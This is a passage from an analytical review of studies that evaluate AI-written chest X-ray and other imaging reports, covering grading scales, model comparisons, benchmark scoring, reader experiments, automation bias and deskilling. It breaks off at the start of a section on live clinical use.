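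The number describes how excusable the error is and the letter describes its likely consequences. A faint cancer hidden behind a rib might be a 2b, and a large pneumothorax that the report doesn't mention would be a 3b.

A separate scale measures how much revision a draft would need. Graders rate a report as acceptable as it is, acceptable after minor revision, acceptable only after major revision, or unacceptable. Researchers usually count the top two grades as passing under a lenient criterion and only the top grade under a strict one. The lenient criterion assumes that the doctor who signs the draft will notice what needs revising. But the graders had been asked to look for faults, so they may have caught some that the doctor would miss.

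Graders also disagree with one another, so most studies use several per case, which increases the number of grades but not the number of patients. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a chest X-ray study in which graders accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, with 8,580 grades for each. The review cautions that these were repeated ratings, not independent cases. If three graders each grade the same 478 reports, and 84.5% of their 1,434 grades are "acceptable", the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points if every grade is treated as independent and 3.2 points if the three graders always agree. The true margin is between the two.

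### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, used this design at Seoul National University Hospital. They began with 1,037 adults who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day between January 2022 and April 2025. They kept the patients with fever or respiratory symptoms, then excluded 22, mostly because the radiologist's report referred to an earlier X-ray, which left 478 patients.

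Five VLMs each wrote a report from a single frontal film, without the patient's history or earlier images. Three thoracic radiologists, one to four years out of specialist training, then graded all six reports for every case in random order. They could see the film but not the CT scan. All rows of the table except the last give percentages of their grades.

| | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
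|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3b | 13.9 | 5.3 | 16.8 | 24.5 | 25.9 | 43.0 |
| Grade 2b or 3b | 30.3 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 38.4 | 57.1 |
| Acceptable, lenient | 74.3 | 84.5 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Acceptable, strict | 43.5 | 58.2 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 25.3 |
| Hallucination | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 17.4 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Clear language | 78.1 | 82.9 | 69.7 | 78.4 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Median length in words | 5 | 10 | 275 | 19 | 46 | 32 |

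AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, did better than the hospital's radiologists on both RADPEER measures and both acceptability criteria. The four open models' reports were less acceptable than the radiologists' by the lenient criterion, though MedGemma's came close. Lingshu and MedVersa wrote the clearest prose but made far more serious errors than AIRead, so doctors can't rely on clear writing as a sign of accuracy.

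Half of the radiologists' reports were five words or shorter, as is common in Korea, and a grader may have counted a finding that the radiologist saw but didn't think worth writing down as a miss. Grading six reports on the same film in one session may also have led to worse grades for the shortest ones, since the grader could notice that a finding mentioned in one report was missing from another. Residents wrote most of the radiologists' reports until February 2024, when a nationwide strike left the emergency work to board-certified radiologists, on top of their normal duties. Reports from after the strike began got a 3b slightly more often than the earlier ones (15.8% against 13.3%).

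The length of the reports must have weakened the blinding too. Nobody would mistake 275 words from MedGemma for a Korean emergency report.

Two of the senior authors own shares in Soombit.ai, the company behind the winning model, AIRead. One is its chief technical officer and the other its medical director. Lim and colleagues state that Lim, who has no ties to the company, controlled and analyzed the data independently. The three graders were also authors. AIRead had another advantage in its training data, about 14 million films with reports, some of them from 11 large Korean hospitals. MedGemma and MedVersa were trained to write chest reports mainly on MIMIC-CXR, where the reports are much longer. AIRead is for research only, and no regulator has cleared it for clinical use.

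The graders often disagreed about which reports were bad. For three or more graders, the usual measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does for two. Lim and colleagues found a kappa of 0.389 for grade 3b over all reports, but only 0.069 for AIRead's. All three graders gave the same verdict on 86% of AIRead's reports, which sounds good until one works out what chance would produce. If each grader had handed out 3b at random to 5.3% of reports, all three would have matched on

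0.947³ + 0.053³ = 0.85

or 85% of them. So the graders agreed that AIRead rarely made serious errors but hardly ever agreed on where it had made them.

AIRead still leads despite this problem. The agreement figures imply that at least two of the three graders gave a 3b to between 3 and 9 of AIRead's 478 reports and to between 22 and 64 of the radiologists'. The clarity ratings are much less reliable. The three graders agreed on the clarity of only 15% of MedGemma's reports, when about 37% would be expected by chance. This could happen if one grader consistently disliked its long lists and the other two did not.

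In this study, hallucination means only reported information that a single frontal film cannot contain, such as a comparison with an earlier film, a measurement or a reference to the patient's history. Reporting a pneumothorax that isn't there counts as an ordinary error. MAIRA-2 had the highest hallucination rate, but Microsoft built it to use earlier films and side views, and the team left those inputs blank. It might well do better with them.

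### What the CT scans showed

The graders' verdicts depend on what a radiologist can see on the film. In one case, every reader thought the film of a 66-year-old woman with a fever was normal, but the CT scan showed faint changes that suggested pneumonia. To check the reports against better evidence, one of three thoracic radiologists reviewed each CT scan for a fixed list of findings, and a program extracted the same findings from the reports. The table gives sensitivity and specificity in percent, and the number of cases found for pneumothorax.

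| | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion | Nodule or mass | Enlarged heart | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 60.7 / 85.1 | 43.1 / 97.5 | 20.5 / 97.0 | 21.3 / 98.3 | 7 of 9 |
| AIRead | 77.8 / 70.6 | 68.3 / 92.0 | 36.6 / 87.4 | 86.7 / 77.9 | 7 of 9 |
| MedGemma | 76.7 / 47.5 | 71.8 / 75.0 | 26.8 / 82.8 | 73.3 / 81.1 | 2 of 9 |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4 / 82.8 | 43.6 / 91.3 | 7.1 / 98.1 | 72.0 / 85.6 | 5 of 9 |
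| MedVersa | 39.3 / 86.9 | 48.0 / 97.1 | 3.6 / 98.4 | 69.3 / 87.3 | 4 of 9 |
| Lingshu | 16.3 / 89.1 | 21.3 / 90.2 | 0.9 / 99.5 | 86.7 / 61.5 | 0 of 9 |

AIRead's advantage is smaller here than in the grades. It reported 44 more true lung opacities than the radiologists, but also 32 more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the emergency doctors would have done about the false alarms, which nobody can learn from old records.

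MedGemma reported a lung opacity in 116 of the 221 patients who had none on CT. But its share of 3b grades was only slightly above the radiologists', probably because RADPEER measures missed findings, and a report that lists every possibility has few of them. Lim and colleagues make a similar point about MedGemma's exhaustive style.

The radiologists' 21.3% for enlarged hearts probably reflects what they chose to write more than what they saw, as with the omissions that Olatunji and colleagues counted. Some abnormalities are also nearly invisible on a plain film. Neither the radiologists nor any model reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through both lungs) or the single case of free air in the abdomen. There are too few cases of the rare findings to rank the radiologists and models on them. For example, AIRead found 7 of 9 pneumothoraces, which is compatible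 with a true sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 97%.

### Acceptability in other studies

Soombit.ai also built KARA-CXR, which Hwang and colleagues at the same hospital tested on X-rays of 1,539 people, taken from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health checkups and a public collection of outpatient films. Seven thoracic radiologists graded the reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the model matched the radiologists under the lenient criterion but did worse under the strict one. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) adds that the comparison with radiologists excluded intensive care patients.

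An earlier model, *CXR-LLaVA*, showed the opposite pattern on 150 public films from Indiana. It nearly matched the original reports by the strict criterion but fell well short by the lenient one. The table compares these results with those of AIRead and MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Each entry gives the model's percentage first, then the radiologists'.

| | Lenient | Strict |
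|---|---|---|
| CXR-LLaVA | 72.7 / 84.0 | 51.3 / 54.0 |
| KARA-CXR | 88.4 / 89.2 | 66.8 / 75.7 |
| AIRead | 84.5 / 74.3 | 58.2 / 43.5 |
| MAIRA-X | – | 79.3 / 84.6 |

A developer who picks the criterion after seeing the results could present either CXR-LLaVA or KARA-CXR as close to radiologists, so the criterion has to be chosen before the grading.

Graders found 43.5% of radiologists' reports acceptable unchanged in one study and 84.6% in another, a spread almost as wide as the models'. Differences in patients, reporting customs and how strict the graders were must explain most of this variation, so a model's percentage means little outside its own study. The difference between the model's and the radiologists' percentages within a study is more informative, although it also depends on who wrote the radiologists' reports and under what conditions.

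KARA-CXR's reports also had higher sensitivity for abnormalities that needed follow-up (81.2%, against 59.4% for the radiologists' reports) but lower specificity (81.0% against 93.6%). Most of the radiologists Hwang and colleagues surveyed said the model's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace theirs.

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, looked more closely at severity. They built MAIRA-X on 2.4 million Mayo Clinic examinations and tested it on other examinations from the same institution, so the validation is internal. Half of the 600 test examinations matched the expected mix of patients, and the rest all showed at least one tube or catheter, which the model has to name and locate. Three of nine radiologists were assigned to each examination, and 561 examinations had a complete set of grades.

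Graders found a critical error, one that might affect the patient's care, in 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the radiologists' original reports. The difference of 1.6 points has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the model's extra errors were omissions. Its reports left out at least one finding or device 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the originals. Errors within a sentence were about equally common in both. A doctor checking a draft may miss an omission because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

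When errors are counted by sentence, the model and the radiologists seem tied, because a report with one dangerous sentence can contain many harmless ones. 97.4% of the model's sentences and 97.7% of the radiologists' were free of errors. An earlier abstract, *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, gave the same 4.6% and 3.0% and called them "comparable". The revised paper describes the model as having slightly more critical errors, which is fairer.

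### A simulated radiology examination

The Australian company Harrison.ai compared its model with the standard for human doctors instead of with their reports. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that simulates part of the examination for Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), which British radiologists take during their training. The real exam papers are not public, so the company assembled 16 substitutes, each with 25 abnormal films worth up to five points per film. A language model marked the answers.

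Examiners set the pass mark using the Angoff method, in which they estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each question and add up the estimates. The pass mark averaged 73.2 out of 125. The company's best system, which combines Harrison.Rad 1.5 with other software, passed 10 of the 16 papers, and Harrison.Rad 1.5 alone passed 8. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and MedGemma passed none.

No radiologist graded these answers, so the result is weaker evidence than it may sound. The company built the model, the examination and the marking scheme. Its radiologists checked some of the pass marks and would have set them lower, at about half the points, so the test is stricter than necessary. But the company ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, roughly 75 words, and both models might have scored higher without these restrictions.

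The mix of cases also mattered. The company simulated an older version of the examination, now retired, in which about half the films are normal and a candidate must get 27 of 30 right. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 17 of 70 simulated papers, and the combined system passed 11. Mall and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the combined system's tendency to describe things in detail, which loses marks on normal films, and these are common in most hospitals.

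Even a genuine pass would mean something different for a model than for a doctor. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) compared how hard 828 questions from Spanish specialist-entry examinations were for people and for models. The rank correlation was 0.40, so many questions that were hard for people were easy for models, and vice versa. An examination tests a few skills on the assumption that a candidate who has them also has the rest. That assumption comes from experience with human candidates and may not hold for models.

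Mall and colleagues also cite an outside test of the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1. In a 2025 challenge run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations on 117 cases. They found the model's reports acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations and radiologists' reports in 79.6%. This older result is probably more useful than the examination for a hospital deciding whether to try the model.

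### Radiology's Last Exam

The Centre for Responsible Autonomous Systems in Healthcare (CRASH Lab) at Ashoka University in India wrote *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), a deliberately difficult test of models built by outside companies. Radiologists at several institutions contributed cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50. Each case had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, and a reverse image search had to find no public copy. Graders who did not know the source of each answer gave one point for the exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

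Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. With 50 cases, the sampling error on GPT-5's score is about 13 points either way, so the test can't rank it against Gemini, but its gap to the board-certified radiologists is far larger than that error. The case selection somewhat favored those radiologists, because cases were included only if two of their peers considered the diagnosis clear.

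Two months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, the same team gave the 50 cases to Google's new model. It scored 51% through the web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface. This was a large improvement over GPT-5, but the comparison with trainees is doubtful. In the original paper, the trainees' scores by type of scan are 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for radiographs. These average to 56%, which is inconsistent with the overall figure of 45%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro only matched the trainees.

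The first version of the test couldn't show whether a model would express uncertainty about cases it couldn't diagnose, because the prompt required a single diagnosis and forbade any statement of uncertainty. RadLE 2.0, which the lab released in 2026, has 200 cases, collects a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each answer, and accepts "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives results for 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the human experts. On the main score, which takes confidence into account, the experts scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

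Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed nearly as many cases correctly as the experts but scored at least 230 points lower, so most of the difference must come from how it handled the cases it got wrong. Open models and those trained specifically for medicine did worse. They attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab plans to add new models as they appear, and several companies have already replaced the models it tested.

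### How to score "I don't know"

In RadLE 2.0, a correct answer with full confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A maximum of 2,000 points over 200 cases means 10 points per case. Suppose one model answers every case with full confidence and gets 110 right. Its score is

110 × 10 − 90 × 10 = 200

Another model answers only the 120 cases it is surest of, gets 90 right, and passes the other 80 to a radiologist. Its score is

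90 × 10 − 30 × 10 = 600

The cautious model's score is three times the other's, although its raw accuracy is lower (45% against 55%). An ordinary benchmark would rank the other model higher, so a developer could raise a model's ranking by training it to guess.

How cautious a model should be depends on the cost of an error. If a correct answer gains G points and a wrong one loses L, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above

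L / (G + L)

If a confident misdiagnosis does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the confidence threshold for giving a diagnosis is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. RadLE 2.0 uses the same stakes for every case, but a hospital would want a higher threshold for a possible cancer than for an old rib fracture. The ranking of the models could change with the threshold.

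RadLE 2.0 also has a handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. The index needs all three because a model could otherwise look safe by referring every case to a radiologist, which wouldn't reduce the radiologist's work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on the index.

A full report needs something finer than one confidence rating, since a model may be sure about the effusion and unsure about the nodule. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* describes ConRad, a method that trains a report-writing model to rate its own confidence. It bases the reward on the logarithmic scoring rule. If a model states a probability p for a claim that is really true with probability q, its expected reward under that rule is

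q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is highest when p equals q, so a model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 70%. The method improved calibration, and its scores for whole reports agreed well with clinicians' judgment. It is meant to highlight doubtful statements so that a radiologist can check them first. That helps only if the confident statements need less checking, which Lotfinia and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL give reason to doubt.

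## Experiments in which clinicians read with the model's help

Most hospitals that want draft reports also want a radiologist to correct and sign them, so the patient depends on the accuracy of the signed report. We can't predict that accuracy from the model's and the radiologist's accuracy alone, because it also depends on which drafts the radiologist accepts, corrects or ignores.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radiologist working alone is right on 94% of films, and that two models each draft 1,000 reports. Model A makes crude errors, such as reporting a large effusion in a clear chest, and the radiologist corrects 85% of them. Model B makes half as many errors, but they are plausible, and the radiologist corrects only 40%. With either model, the radiologist also introduces errors into 2% of the correct drafts.

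| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts the radiologist misses | 30 | 60 |
| Correct drafts the radiologist spoils | 16 | 18 |
| Wrong signed reports | 46 | 78 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the signed reports | 95.4% | 92.2% |

If a is the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the radiologist corrects and w the share of correct drafts that the radiologist spoils, then

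accuracy of signed reports = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

A benchmark measures only a. Model B is more accurate than Model A, but this radiologist does worse with its help than alone. To do as well as with Model A, the radiologist would have to correct 72 of Model B's 100 errors.

Song and colleagues in Seoul found that a good rationale can make a model's errors harder to notice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes how ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from ChatGPT models. When the model gave a better rationale, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions, but their odds of accepting an incorrect one were 1.71 times as high. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a benign-sounding pleural tumor as a sarcoma but explained its choice well, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer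 wrong suggestions.

### The crossover reader study

The usual way to measure how well clinicians read with a model's help is a crossover reader study. Investigators recruit several readers and choose recorded cases with a reference standard. Each reader interprets some cases with the model and the rest without it. After a washout period of several weeks, which gives them time to forget the cases, they read the same cases again with the conditions reversed. Because every reader interprets every case with and without the model, a skilled reader or an easy case can't favor one condition. Balancing the order keeps practice from helping only one condition.

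In a simpler, sequential design, the reader answers unaided, sees the model's output straight away and answers again. But a second look at a film can turn up a missed finding even without a model's help. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) used a randomized crossover instead, because reading order and recall may have biased earlier sequential studies.

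EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* summarizes a large crossover study by Lemke and colleagues in Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the films of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI tools, with 14 days between sessions. Three of the five read faster with help, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy, and several reader-tool pairings did worse on effusions and nodules because of false positives. The reference standard was the original clinical report, supplemented by CT where available, so some of those false positives may have been real findings that the first radiologist left out.

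The choice of comparison also matters. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six residents and two medical students reported 35 bedside chest films in three ways, at least two weeks apart: writing free text, filling in a blank form, and editing a form that an image classifier had already filled in. The study used kappa to measure their agreement with a panel of six expert radiologists.

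| | Time per film | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 s | 0.58 |
| Blank form | 37 s | 0.60 |
| Form filled in by the model | 25 s | 0.71 |
| Model alone | – | 0.81 |

The form filled in by the model saved 63 seconds compared with free text, but a blank form alone saved 51 seconds. If a study compared AI drafts only with free dictation, its estimate of the model's benefit would include time that any good template could save.

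The aided readers also agreed with the panel less than the model did alone. Khoobi and colleagues take this as a sign that readers engaged critically with the model's suggestions. The readers did so, but judged against the panel, their changes made the forms worse on balance. The model was trained on films and reports from the same hospital, so it may have learned local habits of grading severity that the students and junior residents had not.

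### Draft reports for chest radiographs

Hong and colleagues published two studies of AI drafts in 2025, each with five radiologists. The first used 758 films and AIRead, the model that did best in the Seoul emergency department study. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* identifies the source of the films as PadChest, a public collection. The radiologists read every film without a draft, and later read them all again with one. The times below cover all the films. The team checked sensitivity and specificity on 258 of them, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* gives the range across the five readers.

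| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading time | 34.2 s | 19.8 s |
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest reader | 54.2–80.7% | 71.1–80.8% |
| Specificity, lowest to highest reader | 84.9–93.4% | 85.2–87.3% |

The drafts made the readers perform more alike. The reader with the lowest sensitivity gained at least 17 points, while the highest sensitivity barely changed. The reader with the highest specificity lost at least 6 points, so their false-positive rate roughly doubled, from 6.6% to at least 12.7%. A hospital may welcome more consistent reports, but two radiologists who start from the same draft are a weaker check on each other.

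AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reproduces one film that shows how this can happen. Three of the five radiologists reported a nodule when they read the film without the model's draft. The draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. With the draft, four radiologists used that term and only one still mentioned a nodule. This change may have spared the patient a follow-up scan if the draft was right, but if the draft was wrong, it led radiologists to drop a finding that needed one. The model's sensitivity for nodules was 80%, compared with 86.7% for the unaided radiologists.

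The second study used 756 public films and draft reports from KARA-CXR. Reading time fell by a quarter over the experiment, from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The radiologists had drafts at both the start and the end, so the gain came from familiarity with the task, the software or both. This casts some doubt on the 42% saving with AIRead, because all the unaided reading came first in that study and only the aided session could benefit from practice.

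The share of KARA-CXR drafts that the radiologists signed without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have learned when to trust the model or started checking less carefully. Hong and colleagues found that the greater acceptance did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (Applied Radiology, 2025) reports that acceptance was 68.9% for normal films and 52.6% for abnormal ones. Researchers from Soombit.ai and the technology company Kakaocorp co-wrote the first study.

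### Simulated drafts and suggested text

Investigators who want to control the errors in draft reports have to create the drafts themselves instead of taking them from a real model. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had GPT-4 turn the original reports of 20 chest CT scans into drafts and add one to three errors to half of the drafts. One board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported ten scans starting from a draft and ten starting from the standard template for a normal scan. Each reader saw each scan only once, so the study needed no washout period, but a reader's times with and without drafts come from different scans.

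Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts. The savings varied by reader, and one reader's mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without. That is about 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, far too few to show that the drafts were safe. The error-free drafts also contained the original radiologist's findings, which no current model could supply as reliably. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company, and one of them co-founded it.

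A model can also suggest text while the radiologist writes. In Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Radiology Workflows Through Collaborative AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Reporting*, three radiologists reported 50 MIMIC-CXR films twice, once with VLM suggestions they could accept, change or reject. Writing time fell by 7.8% with the suggestions, which could be chance (p = 0.08). It fell by 18% for complex reports, and by as much as 27% for radiologists who accepted many suggestions. Report quality stayed stable on automatic metrics, but these can miss dangerous errors.

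Time saved in a quiet experiment may not carry over to a working day full of interruptions. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes radiologists at Northwestern using AI drafts in live work. A larger reader study for chest CT, *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)*, is led by Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital and has a planned enrollment of 100. Board-certified radiologists report some complex cases from a complete AI draft and others from scratch, and senior doctors judge the reports without knowing which are which. The registry lists the trial as recruiting, with a start date of June 2026, and the main results are expected to be complete at the end of December 2026. Unlike Acosta and colleagues' pilot, the trial uses drafts from a real system. The company United Imaging Intelligence is one of the collaborators.

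### An ultrasound agent and its readers

A study may involve radiologists without measuring whether the model helps them. *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for 18 conditions of the liver, gallbladder and nearby organs, writes a report and predicts which patients will have their gallbladder removed. Its average AUC was 0.826 at Johns Hopkins, where it was trained, 0.781 on cases from Stanford and 0.667 on cases from a hospital in China. These figures, and its sensitivity of only 15.6% for cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), describe the model alone.

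The surgical predictions also come from software rather than readers. The predictor used the system's own reports, along with diagnosis codes and patient details. It identified 60% of the patients who had surgery and was right about 72% of patients overall. About 15% of patients had surgery, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. These figures imply that fewer than a third of the patients it predicted would have surgery did.

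In a study by Guo and colleagues, radiologists could tell the system's unedited reports from human ones with 85% accuracy. After a clinician had spent an average of 68 seconds editing each report, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. The abstract describes the generated reports as indistinguishable from expert ones, but this is true only of the edited versions. The study did not test whether radiologists made better diagnoses with the system, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure time saved.

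### What readers miss when the model is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a doctor to accept a false finding or to overlook a real one that the software did not flag. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

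Researchers can measure how often clinicians follow a model's mistakes by deliberately introducing errors. Pesapane and colleagues in Milan gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms with AI ratings of how suspicious each one was, and secretly moved 30% of the ratings up or down by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the altered rating first, they gave the same rating in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1%. Some of those matches may be coincidence, since two radiologists can easily differ by one category. Coincidence can't explain the results from the other half of the experiment, in which radiologists gave their own rating first. They changed a correct answer to match the wrong AI rating in 61 of 180 readings, or 33.9%.

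When the wrong rating came first, the least experienced radiologists followed it most often (41.7%), but the most experienced still did so 30.0% of the time. Both kinds of error fell by about half when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, but the heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists may simply have grown warier. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations made no statistically significant difference. Clinicians who saw biased predictions were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

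An AI tool's real errors can mislead readers as much as planted ones. Taib and colleagues in Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers found to five or six, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers' gaze paused slightly less often when the tool had missed the cancer, 0.44 times per second against 0.47. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less carefully (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

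Readers recalled fewer healthy women with the tool's help, even when the tool had wrongly marked their mammograms. On 14 such mammograms, median specificity rose from 21% without help to 39% with it. The order of the sessions could explain part of both results. The aided session always came second, and if readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by then, they would have missed more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. Even so, a loss of 32 points is large, and readers may just as easily miss findings that a draft report omits.

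False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI had marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of cases as clearly normal, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clearly normal both with and without the AI.

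These studies cover individual tasks, and their rates are hard to compare. For example, in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgment 38 times. That rate is only 7%, but it is a share of all 560 aided estimates, including those where the advice was right. Right advice corrected a wrong judgment 29 times. Wrong advice was no more likely to mislead the pathologists under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no experiment that had given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

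### Loss of skill

Doctors must keep the skill to work without a model if they are to catch its errors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several Polish centers started using it to help find polyps. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the 6-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the team accounted for patients' age and sex.

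The study was observational and didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have changed over the same period. Once AI was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a reassuring signal.

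Polyp detectors mark spots on live video while the doctor moves the camera, whereas a VLM produces a full draft for the radiologist to edit. A radiologist who edits drafts all day might lose the habit of searching a film systematically, but the colonoscopy results can't show whether that happens because they come from a different type of AI.

### How far "a radiologist checks it" works

A radiologist's check will catch some of a model's errors, probably a larger share of the false findings than of the omissions. The best evidence for having clinicians read with a model's help comes from pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with an AI prediction on screen against their unaided diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses fell from 905 without the prediction to 460 with it. The pathologists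 replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one only 12 times. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows where the remaining errors came from.

| Prediction on screen | Readings | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5,144 | 4,778 | 366 |
| Wrong | 120 | 26 | 94 |

The pathologists did much better with the model than alone, mainly because it was so often right. In the 120 readings where the model was wrong, they reached the correct diagnosis only 22% of the time. In 81 of those readings, they had made an error without the model and ended up agreeing with its wrong prediction. They were wrong in 17% of all unaided readings, so if their errors were unrelated to the model's, they would have made about 21 unaided errors among those 120. A hospital therefore can't estimate how many mistakes will get past both by multiplying the two error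 rates, because people and models tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

The 12 harmful changes also look less reassuring given how few chances there were for them to occur. At most 39 of the 120 readings started with a correct diagnosis, so the pathologists gave up at least 31% of the correct answers that the model contradicted. That is close to the one-third in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment. The total harm was small because the model was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, so a hospital where it made more errors could expect more harm.

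Radiologists catch more errors when their task is to find them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports containing planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and other radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. These rates may not hold for doctors signing a long list of drafts, because the planted errors included spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, and the participants were proofreading for an experiment.

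Taib and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence against relying on the check, because the readers missed cancers they had found without help. This risk matters for report-writing models because most of MAIRA-X's extra errors were omissions. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists record their own impression before they see the AI's. This made little difference in their own experiment, where readers followed the AI's wrong ratings in about a third of readings either way. Recording an impression first would also take up some of the time that drafts are supposed to save.

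## Studies in live clinical work

Reading experiments mostly use recorded cases, so a mistake harms nobody and the readers know it. In a live study, clinicians use the model on patients who are waiting for an answer, and sign reports that go into the medical record. Investigators can see whether the model saves doctors time on an ordinary shift and gets the information it needs soon enough.

### Draft reports at Northwestern

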